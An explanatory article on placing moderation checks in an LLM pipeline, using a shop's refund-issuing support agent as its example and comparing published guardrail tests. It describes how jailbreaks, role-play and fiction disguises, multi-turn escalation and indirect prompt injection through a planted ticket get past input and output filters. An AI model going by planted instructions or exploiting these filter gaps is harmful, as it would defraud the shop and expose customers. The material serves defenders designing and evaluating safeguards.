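# Where to Place Moderation Checks in an LLM Pipeline

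## Where in an LLM pipeline can a moderation check sit?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies usually build an application around the model that adds standing instructions, looks up documents, connects the model to other software and delivers the reply to customers. Text moves through this application in a series of steps, called a pipeline, and developers can inspect it at almost any step. A moderation check, which developers often call a guardrail, is any rule, classifier or model that reads text in the pipeline and can block, edit, flag or escalate it. A rule can be as simple as a limit on refunds. A classifier is a program trained to sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless.

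The position of a moderation check determines which text it can inspect and what it can still prevent. A check on a customer's message runs early enough to stop everything that follows, but there is no answer to inspect yet. If the check runs on the answer instead, it can inspect the full reply, but the application may already have taken an action such as sending a payment.

### One request through a shop's assistant

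Suppose an online shop sells kitchen goods and runs a support assistant. The assistant searches the shop's help articles, reads the tickets customers file, looks up orders and can issue refunds. It is an agent, an application in which the model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The functions the model can call are its tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. Order lookup is a retrieval tool, and the refund function is an execution tool.

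An input check runs before the model answers or alongside it. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The pipeline then holds the customer's message and the system prompt, which is the shop's standing set of instructions to the model. If the check runs first and blocks the message, the application has touched no records.

The application next searches the help articles for passages on damaged goods. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual method. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest, and adds their text to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before producing its next output. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Shop staff wrote most of the articles months ago, though a manufacturer may have supplied the kettle's manual.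 A retrieval check can therefore run when the shop adds an article to its index, with no customer waiting, or when a search fetches the article. So far the application has run a search and changed nothing.

The model then asks for the customer's order and any related tickets, and the shop's software returns them. A single record can contain material from several sources. The shop's system fills in the price, the customer types the delivery note, and a ticket may quote an email from someone else. A tool-result check reads this material before the model does, but after the tool has run. That timing matters little for a lookup, but if the tool changes something, the check comes too late to stop the change.

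With the order and the returns policy in its context, the model proposes a refund. It writes a short structured request that names the refund tool, the order and the amount, and everything it has read so far has shaped that request. An action check reads the proposed call before it runs and is the last chance to stop the refund before money moves. The earlier lookups were also tool calls, so the shop could have put an action check before each of them. *SoK* describes the agent's work as a loop of planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the state, which repeats until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses. So one customer message can lead to a dozen proposed actions and as many tool results.

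Finally, the model tells the customer that the refund has gone through and the money should arrive within five days. An output check reads this answer before the user sees it, or while the user sees it, since many applications display text as the model produces it. An exchange check is an output check that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Both can withhold the reply, but they can't reverse the refund.

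### Who writes the dangerous text

Some users want harmful help, such as a threatening letter to a neighbour, and ask for it in the shop's chat window. The dangerous request is then in the pipeline from the start, and the model adds dangerous text only if it complies. A user who expects a refusal may disguise the request. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey that covers guardrails, studies such prompts, known as jailbreaks, which are built to get past a model's safety mechanisms and draw out harmful output.

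In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in content that the model reads. Kim and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot interact with the agent but can alter a web page or document that the agent will later retrieve. In the shop, a fraudster might file a ticket containing an instruction for the assistant to refund some other order. An input check that reads only the user's harmless message about the cracked kettle would miss this instruction, because it arrives with the ticket search. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detector for manipulative text, likewise treats "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks" as different risks with different attackers. The distinction can blur in practice, because the fraudster is also a customer who typed the ticket into a form. Whether a text comes from "the user" therefore depends on whose request the assistant is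 handling.

Private data can leak without a malicious author. A customer's address in an order record is accurate, and the customer supplied it for a good reason. It becomes dangerous when the assistant shows it to a different customer or passes it to an outside service. Kim and colleagues list unintended tool outputs and logging, as well as deliberate theft, among the ways agents leak personal data. Whether a message is safe therefore depends on who receives it as much as on what it says. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a credential for the messaging service Slack. The agent can safely use the credential to post a meeting summary until it has read a confidential document. A leak can also occur before the model answers, if another company runs the model and the shop regards sending customer data to that company as a disclosure. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, the documentation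 for an agent-building tool, presents blocking such transfers as a main purpose of the tool's checks.

The remaining risk is that the model gives a false or harmful answer to an innocent question. For example, a customer asks how long the returns period lasts, and the assistant answers 90 days when the help article says 30. Or the assistant tells the customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's misleading statement to a customer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports a wider pattern of chatbots filling gaps with invented answers that resemble company policy, while courts, regulators and insurers leave the business to pay. A check on the question can't detect such an error, and a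 check on the answer alone often can't either. "You have 90 days" is an ordinary sentence, so a check can only identify it as wrong by comparing it with the returns policy.

These risks can occur together. The planted ticket could contain an instruction to reveal another customer's address. In that case, a stranger wrote the instruction, an honest customer supplied the address, and the model wrote the sentence that disclosed it. Each text passes a different point in the pipeline, so the shop has several chances to stop the attack.

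### What a check can do, and how it can err

A check can block the text or the action, in which case the user typically gets a stock refusal. It can also redact only the offending part. Cloudera's tool, for instance, can replace a sensitive value with a placeholder before the model receives it. A, third option is to let a suspicious document through with a note warning the model that its contents are data and carry no authority. Microsoft's spotlighting similarly re-encodes third-party documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's words. This makes the documents longer, and the model occasionally confuses users by mentioning the encoding.

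Escalating means handing the decision to someone or something else, such as a staff member who approves large refunds. Logging means recording the event and letting it pass. Developers can also chain checks in a cascade, running a check that needs little compute on everything and one that needs more on whatever the first check flags.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a public-preview standard for policy checks on agents, defines most of these responses as fixed verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform, which includes redaction. "Warn" means that the application proceeds and records or displays a warning, which is closer to logging than to warning the model. The check fails closed, meaning that an error in the check counts as a denial. The shop would therefore be unable to issue refunds while the checking software was down. It might accept that for refunds, but not for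 questions about opening hours.

Any check makes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. If the shop's input check flags 20 of 1,000 harmless messages and misses 3 of 10 harmful ones, its false positive rate is 2% and its miss rate is 30%. Making the check stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate.

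Published figures do not always measure either rate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure combines correct and mistaken triggers as a share of all sessions, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from it.

Two further measures describe the whole system. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes when nobody is attacking it, and it falls if checks interfere with legitimate refunds.

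### Checks and the model's own refusals

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. These refusals are part of the model wherever it is deployed, while a check is a separate component that a developer can add, tighten or remove without any retraining. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool calls, describes the two as complementary, with the external check catching mistakes that a trained model still makes.

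Wang and colleagues put the relationship formally. Let P be the user's prompt, R the model's response, G the harmful goal and GR the guardrail. When the guardrail inspects the prompt, a jailbreak succeeds only if

Assess(GR, P) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True.

An attack succeeds if the guardrail lets the prompt P through and the model produces a response R that a judge classifies as meeting the harmful goal. For a guardrail that inspects the output, the first condition applies to R instead of P. Suppose 100 attackers try the shop's assistant, the input check lets 30 through, and the model refuses 24 of those. The check's miss rate is 30%, but the attack success rate is 6%. One cannot calculate the attack success rate by multiplying the miss rate by the model's general failure rate, because a disguise that gets past the check may also be unusually effective against the model.

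Anthropic's classifiers are AI systems separate from the model, so it can release the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic sold Fable to everyone with a full set of classifiers and gave selected organisations Mythos with some of those safeguards lifted. When a classifier flags a request to Fable in an area such as cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking tasks, with the classifiers set to block outright, Fable made no progress, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

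Tests of a bare model are therefore a poor guide to how a deployed one behaves. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that when guardrails block, rewrite or retry a model's responses, the behaviour users observe can differ substantially from that of the model evaluated alone.

Separation also has a drawback. The model has the whole conversation in its context when it refuses or complies, whereas classifiers, as Microsoft observes, often receive only isolated text, without the tool that is about to run or the data the agent has already read. Instructions in the system prompt ("never refund more than the order's price") cannot replace a check, because they sit in the same stream of text as the user's message and the fraudster's ticket, and the model may follow the wrong instructions. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the refund with the price do not read the ticket,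 so its text cannot affect the result.

### What toolkits call the five points

Developers rarely build all these checks from scratch, and the toolkits they use have their own terms for them. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls its checks rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* defines five kinds, including input, retrieval, output and execution rails. Input rails can reject or alter the user's message, retrieval rails can do the same to each fetched passage, and output rails can do the same to the answer. Execution rails apply to a tool's inputs and outputs, so the term covers both action checks and tool-result checks.

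Dialog rails steer the conversation, so they have no counterpart among the shop's five points. They convert a message into a standard form that expresses the user's intent, then determine whether to run an action, call the model or send a prewritten reply. The shop could use one to make the assistant always ask for an order number before discussing a refund. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output rails are the most common.

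Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, can run moderation checks at four "intervention points". The two that concern tools are in preview and available only for agents. Foundry scans retrieved documents for planted instructions at the user input or tool response point, depending on how the documents enter the system. The Agent Control Specification defines eight points, including one at agent startup and one at shutdown.

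| Point in the shop's pipeline | NeMo Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Input rail | User input | input |
| Retrieved documents | Retrieval rail | User input or tool response | pre_model_call |
| Tool results | Execution rail | Tool response | post_tool_call |
| Proposed actions | Execution rail | Tool call | pre_tool_call |
| Answer | Output rail | Output | post_model_call, output |

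The points differ in ways that aren't apparent from their names. A Foundry check on a model can either annotate (flag a problem without stopping it) or annotate and block. For agents, Microsoft lists only annotate and block, so the shop could not use the annotate-only setting to watch a new check for a week before letting it interrupt customers. Foundry's groundedness check, which tests whether an answer follows from its source documents and might catch the invented 90-day returns period, is also available for models but not yet for agents.

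One guardrail can also override another. In Foundry, an agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's guardrail, but one assigned to the agent replaces the model's entirely. In Microsoft's example, a developer sets violence detection on the model, then gives the agent a guardrail that covers only user input and output. Foundry then scans the input and output at the agent's setting, but does not scan tool calls or tool responses.

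## What does checking the user's message catch and miss?

An input check is usually a classifier that reads the customer's message and returns a verdict, often with a score for each category of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open classifier of this kind and leaves the application to decide how to act on the verdict. The application can block the message, log it, send it to a larger model, or ask the customer to clarify. Two businesses can therefore run the same classifier with different thresholds, and the kitchen shop might block a message that a research lab would only log.

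Blocking a message at the input stops everything that follows and saves the shop the cost of an answer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer pays only for the check if the message is blocked, but pays for checking the message, generating the answer and checking the answer if the answer is blocked. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also recommends running input checks before the parts of a workflow that are costly or have side effects. The benefit depends on the check finishing first. By default, OpenAI's toolkit starts the check and the model together to save time, so the model may run a tool before the check finishes.

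### Three cloud platforms on the same prompts

In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Its testers used the same model on all three and turned on every filter for harmful content and prompt attacks at the strictest settings. They finished before 10 March 2025.

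The 1,000 harmless prompts included trivia questions, maths problems, code to review and requests for images. Some contained words such as "kill" in an innocent sense. The testers took the 123 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and picked ones that human reviewers had judged successful in earlier attacks.

| Blocked by the input filter | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
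|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts (of 123) | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Harmless prompts (of 1,000) | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2, but also blocked 125 more harmless ones. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them jailbreak attempts. At these rates, either filter would stop about nine of the ten, but Platform 2's would also block about 60 harmless messages and Platform 3's about 1,300.

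The real number would depend on what the customers write, so a false positive rate measured on someone else's mix of prompts is a weak guide. Maths questions account for 95 of Platform 3's 131 mistakes and code reviews for another 25, and few people would send either to a kitchen shop. All the harmless prompts that the other two platforms blocked at the input were code reviews, so a company with a coding assistant has more reason to worry about false positives than the shop does.

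Unit 42 lists 71 jailbreak misses across the three platforms, and 59 of them involved prompts that asked the model to play a character or act out a scene. (The list shows 51 misses for Platform 1, although 65 blocks out of 123 prompts should leave 58.) *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another classifier, reports similar failures: long fictional stories that seem to dilute the signs of harm, indirect wording, and requests for misinformation phrased as ordinary writing tasks. A shop customer who wants to frighten a neighbour might ask for a scene from a crime novel in which one neighbour writes to another.

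Few of these misses led to harm, because the model itself refused. Unit 42 found that Platform 1's input filter missed nearly half the jailbreak prompts, but only five, about 4% of all the jailbreak prompts, produced harmful content. On the other two platforms, none of the prompts that passed the input filter produced any.

### Why the output filters scored so low

In the same comparison, the output filters caught harmful answers to two of the 123 jailbreak prompts on Platform 1 (1.6%), one on Platform 2 (0.8%) and none on Platform 3. An output filter can only catch harmful text that the model has written, so it has nothing to block when the model refuses. These figures therefore do not show that output checks are useless.

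The output filters look much better in a second set of results from Unit 42. The model refused 109 of the 123 prompts and gave harmful answers to the other 14. The output filters stopped nine of these answers (64%) on Platform 1, 13 (93%) on Platform 2 and eight (57%) on Platform 3.

Unit 42 describes the test in two inconsistent ways. In one description, the output filters handled only the prompts that had passed the input filters, which seems to fit the low counts. In the other, the testers had switched the input filters off, so all 123 prompts reached the model, which seems to fit the high counts. Unit 42 never reconciles the two. Even the better figures are based on 14 answers from a single model, so one answer changes a platform's score by seven percentage points.

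Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products and offers them at the end of Unit 42's report, so it has an interest in finding gaps in cloud platforms' built-in filters. The report doesn't name the platforms, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same ones. The results have also aged. AWS, for example, periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action by customers, so a business choosing a platform now would need to test each one with its own prompts.

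### Admitting only requests that fit the purpose

The filters in Unit 42's test look for signs of harm or manipulation. The shop could instead check whether a request relates to buying kitchen goods. OpenAI's documentation gives an example of a customer-support agent with an input check that rejects maths homework. That check covers only one unwanted purpose, so the shop would need more of them for poems, medical advice and everything else people ask chatbots for.

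*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that instead starts from an allowlist, a written list of the kinds of request an agent exists to handle. The shop's allowlist might cover order status, returns, refunds and product care. At Uber, a language model drafts the list from the agent's code, tools, instructions and product requirements. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, while the team looks for legitimate requests that the draft left out. Once blocking is turned on, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B receives the list with each message and outputs a single token, allow or block. The same model checks the agent's answers against a separate list of expected responses.

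To test the design, Pal and colleagues built a benchmark around four agents, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The main test used 2,000 messages, about half of them legitimate and the rest split between attacks and out-of-scope requests. The hardest out-of-scope requests were sensible ones meant for a different agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

| What the classifier received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
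|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A blocklist lists what the agent should reject. On its own, it caught few out-of-scope messages, since a hotel booking doesn't resemble any known attack. Adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist prevented 27 misses but caused 46 more wrongful blocks. In real traffic, where legitimate messages far outnumber the rest, wrongful blocks would outnumber prevented misses by even more. Pal and colleagues preferred the revised allowlist alone. They had revised it after studying errors on these same messages, which could have inflated the result, but a list revised on half of the benchmark reached 96.0% accuracy on the other half.

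These percentages combine results for users' messages and agents' answers, so they do not isolate the input check. A smaller comparison, using queries to one of Uber's production agents, comes closer. The chosen model approved 99% to 100% of legitimate queries, 5% of out-of-scope queries and 15% of attacks. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, was about as good at rejecting bad queries but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate ones. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of interactions and wrongly allows under 2%. In a load test on a single accelerator, 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds.

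An attacker who knows the list of allowed requests has an advantage. Pal and colleagues gave AI attackers its exact wording and several attempts each, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks from the strongest attacker. That may overstate its resilience, because the attacking models refused to write attacks between 17% and 71% of the time on the first turn.

A purpose list would let the shop block the crime-novel request without deciding whether the scene is a disguised threat. It would also frustrate some honest customers. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a legitimate request with something off-limits or off-topic, so a customer who asks for a refund and adds a question about football might get no help with either. The list would also miss many abusive requests that fit the assistant's purpose. For example, the assistant is meant to handle complaints about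 damaged goods, so the shop would need its order records or a photograph to detect a false report of a cracked kettle.

### Text that arrives after the check

Pal and colleagues exclude indirect prompt injection from their evaluation. The fraudster's planted ticket is an example of this attack, and it enters the pipeline only after the input check has approved the honest message about the kettle. Better training or a stricter threshold for the input check would not help, because the check classified that message correctly.

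Applications that split work among several agents widen this gap. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. If the shop's reception agent reads the ticket and hands the case to a refund agent, the fraudster's words enter the refund agent's context without another input check. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

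Some products let the developer choose how much of the prompt to check. AWS, for example, allows a guardrail to check only the user's words and skip the search results and conversation history. The shop could instead have the guardrail check everything, including the planted ticket, but the added documents can also cause guardrail errors.

### Harm spread over several messages

An input check that reads one message at a time can miss a threat that develops over several messages. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to draft a complaint about a missing parcel, then asks for a firmer tone. The customer next asks to address the letter to the neighbour who signed for the parcel, and finally to mention the school that the neighbour's children attend. Each request looks ordinary on its own, so the check may pass all four even though the finished letter is a threat.

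*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually in this way, and argues that a detector must consider the dialogue history. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested how well existing classifiers detect attacks when they don't read the model's latest answer. They set each classifier's threshold so that it halted 5% of harmless conversations, and counted an attack as missed if the classifier let a malicious message through to the model. The six classifiers missed between about 70% and 99% of the attacks written by people.

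Some classifiers performed very differently on attacks written by AI than on those written by humans. WildGuard missed only 2% to 12% of the AI-written attacks, compared with about 70% of the human-written ones. A developer who tests an input check only on AI-written attacks could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. These miss rates are for the check alone, and the model might still have refused some of the messages that got through.

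Giving a classifier the conversation history does not reliably help it catch attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested one small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, with and without the earlier turns. History lowered its miss rate slightly on the human-written attacks, from about 79% to 77%, but raised it on the AI-written ones from between 59% and 70% to about 86%. Their own method combines a classifier's score with a measure of how far a message is from a set of harmless ones. It beat every classifier they compared at the 5% setting but still missed about 60% of the human-written attacks.

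The method can also guarantee that it stops a chosen share of attacks if future attacks resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but attackers have no reason to keep using the old techniques. Stopping a larger share also means halting more harmless conversations.

Agents face a version of the problem in which a harmful goal is divided into steps that each look legitimate. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 such tasks for agents that operate computers. Four guard models flagged between 0.9% and 4.1% of the first steps. When Feng and colleagues joined all the steps into one text, the best model flagged only 27% of the tasks, and the other three flagged 15% to 17%. Those three belong to one family and scored almost the same despite differing more than tenfold in size, so Feng and colleagues suspect the training data more than the models' capacity.

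### Innocent questions with harmful answers

Even an input check that classified every message correctly would miss harm that first appears in the answer. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,250 prompts and answers at Microsoft. Annotators rated each prompt and each answer separately for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, on a scale from safe to high severity. Of the 141 answers they rated harmful, 109 (77%) followed prompts that were also rated harmful to some degree. A perfect check on the prompts would have caught those and missed the other 32.

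The annotators rated 29 of the missed answers low in severity, three medium and none high. All seven of the most severe answers followed harmful prompts, so an input check covers the worst cases in these four categories fairly well. However, only about one in eight of the harmful prompts led to a harmful answer. Blocking them all would also have blocked many safe answers, including explained refusals and offers of help. Hu and colleagues' annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, and the model ran with its content filters off, so the proportions in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

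The shop's more likely problems, such as the invented 90-day returns period, fall outside those categories. Replies can also unexpectedly contain private data. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. If a customer of the shop asked for the courier's number and got another customer's, nothing in the request would have triggered the input check. An exchange check would cover both the request and the number, but it would still need a way to identify whose number it was.

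## What does checking the answer catch and miss?

An output check reads what the model has written, so it can judge the harm directly. A customer might ask outright for a threatening letter to a neighbour, present it as a scene from a crime novel or build it up over four messages. An output check only has to recognise the resulting letter, rather than each of these approaches, as an input check must. Unit 42's comparison showed that products vary in how well their output checks do this. An output check can also catch the effects of a planted instruction, such as another customer's address in the reply.

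Checking the answer uses more compute than blocking the message, but it spares customers some needless refusals, since most of the harmful prompts in Hu and colleagues' study led to safe answers.

An output check can't recognise every harmful answer from the text alone, because the invented 90-day returns period and a stranger's phone number both look ordinary. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter in its Azure OpenAI service can detect information in an answer that identifies a particular person. Blocking such answers could stop the assistant from giving a customer someone else's number, but also from confirming the customer's own delivery address.

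### Checking an answer while the customer reads it

If an application streams its answers, displaying the text as the model produces it, an output check has to work on an unfinished answer. The developer then has to decide whether customers may see text before it has been checked.

The safest choice is to hold back the whole answer until the check has finished. When an application requests an answer in one piece and Azure's filter blocks it, Azure normally returns none of it, though part of a long answer occasionally gets through. The drawback is that users wait longer to see any text. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, in which the first text took an average of 3.7 seconds to arrive with streaming off (7.4 seconds at worst) and 0.55 seconds with streaming on.

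One compromise is to check the answer in batches. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, its set of configurable checks. The guardrail holds back one or more pieces of the answer, scans them and then releases them. Microsoft explains that Azure's default works the same way, so text reaches the customer in blocks instead of word by word. The customer may see a harmless opening before the answer breaks off.

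Batches have to be long enough to make sense on their own. The example settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* use batches of 200 tokens (word fragments), or about 150 English words. Each check also rereads 50 tokens from the previous batch, which helps catch a threat split between the two.

Developers can also show the text before checking it and withdraw it if the check finds a problem. AWS and Microsoft both call this asynchronous filtering. AWS sends each piece to the customer immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later pieces once it finds a problem. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In its example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags about 990 characters that the application has already received. The application itself then has to remove the text from the screen.

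Many replies from a shop's assistant are shorter than a thousand characters, so in asynchronous mode a customer could read another customer's full address before the filter responded. Deleting it from the screen wouldn't undo the leak. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools.

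A speed figure can mislead if it doesn't specify whether text was checked before or after it was sent. NVIDIA's 0.55-second average came from a configuration that sends each batch to the user before checking it, so it doesn't measure how long a customer would wait for checked text.

Developers also need to plan for a filter that fails. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. This is the opposite of the fail-closed rule in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. Developers who would rather send nothing than unchecked text have to look for that error and withhold the answer themselves.

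### Separate checks on the question and the answer

Anthropic has tested several generations of output checks against paid attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first, which uses one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. It targets a narrow risk, detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The name comes from the system's "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample questions and answers of each kind. Anthropic then multiplies these samples by translating and rephrasing them and adding known styles of jailbreak, and trains the classifiers on the result. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and train again.

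The output classifier has to decide before the answer is complete. After every token, it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. Training penalises wrong estimates at every token, including those near the start. In the later part of training, the estimate at each point becomes the highest score so far:

p(t) = max(s(1), s(2), …, s(t)),

where s(t) is the classifier's score after token t. This matches what happens in use. Once a score crosses the threshold, the stream stops, and no later score can restart it. One false alarm anywhere in a long harmless answer is therefore enough to cut it off.

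Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably draws detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people took an active part. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had found a method that drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a product.

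A bug caused one reported case that looked like a universal jailbreak. The system kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged it. That is roughly 500 characters, about half the delay that Azure's asynchronous mode allows.

A sample of the attackers' prompts gives a rough idea of what each part contributed. A model with only its trained refusals gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two defenses, but these figures don't show how it would perform alone.

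An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Sharma and colleagues report that it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase that could be due to chance.

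Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week. The 339 participants who passed at least one of its eight questions held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, and a real attacker wouldn't have that feedback. The result still showed that a determined attacker could beat the pair of classifiers.

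### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the weakness to attackers' ability to arrange a conversation so that neither the user's messages nor the model's answers looked harmful alone. For example, "Number 14, and she's usually home by six" is a helpful answer if a customer asked which neighbour had taken in a parcel, but a dangerous one if the customer asked where a former partner now lives. An output check that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

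Such attacks also make the model's answers worse, because the model has to work around the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other, so an attacker who gets past the checks may receive a poor answer. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

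Their remedy was an exchange check. The classifier first reads the prompt alone, as an input check would, then reads the answer alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model produces it. In the tests, this one classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the checks needed 50% more computing.

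Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested both designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The older pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate.

These counts alone are weak evidence. Suppose the two designs were equally robust. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of occurring there. The probability of two or fewer is then

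P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

Luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. This calculation assumes the failures were independent, but one red-teamer's discovery could lead to several more.

The two designs also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the earlier work found that the classifiers were the main factor in how well the system resisted attack. That is plausible, but testing both designs on the same model would have settled it.

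Other results favour the exchange check. Red-teamers found four attacks on the older pair that got answers to all eight questions at half detail or better, and they estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. They found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also refused fewer real queries (0.038% against 0.073%), so its robustness didn't come from being stricter with everyone.

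Two later systems, which also read both sides of the conversation, had six serious failures in 767,000 queries. Adding them to the exchange classifier's results gives eight failures in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation then gives a probability of about 0.045. This is stronger evidence, but the later systems also used newer classifiers, and Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. The best argument for an exchange check is still that a classifier can't judge meaning that depends on text it never receives.

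### How a cascade and a probe cut the cost

To reduce the extra computing, Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier passes anything it flags to a larger one that needs about three times as much computing. Because a flag from the small classifier only triggers this second check, developers can make that classifier very sensitive without annoying customers. It flagged about 10% of traffic.

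Suppose the small classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses three. For 100 exchanges, the cascade uses 100 units on the first stage and 30 on the 10 exchanges that reach the second, compared with 300 if the large classifier ran on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

A two-stage cascade wrongly blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, but it lets a harmful exchange through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second misses 5 of the remaining 98, the cascade misses 7. Improving the second stage can't recover the first 2, because that stage never receives them.

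The cascade used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing and had almost the same rate of serious failures. Much of the saving in computing came from newer classifiers and more efficient software, since the updated large classifier by itself used about a third as much computing. Experts working outside the reward programme still found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

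Most of the remaining cost lay in the first stage, so the next step was to replace it with something nearly free. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

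z = W · a + b,

where a is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. A standard function then converts the score z into a probability of harm, with zero corresponding to 50%.

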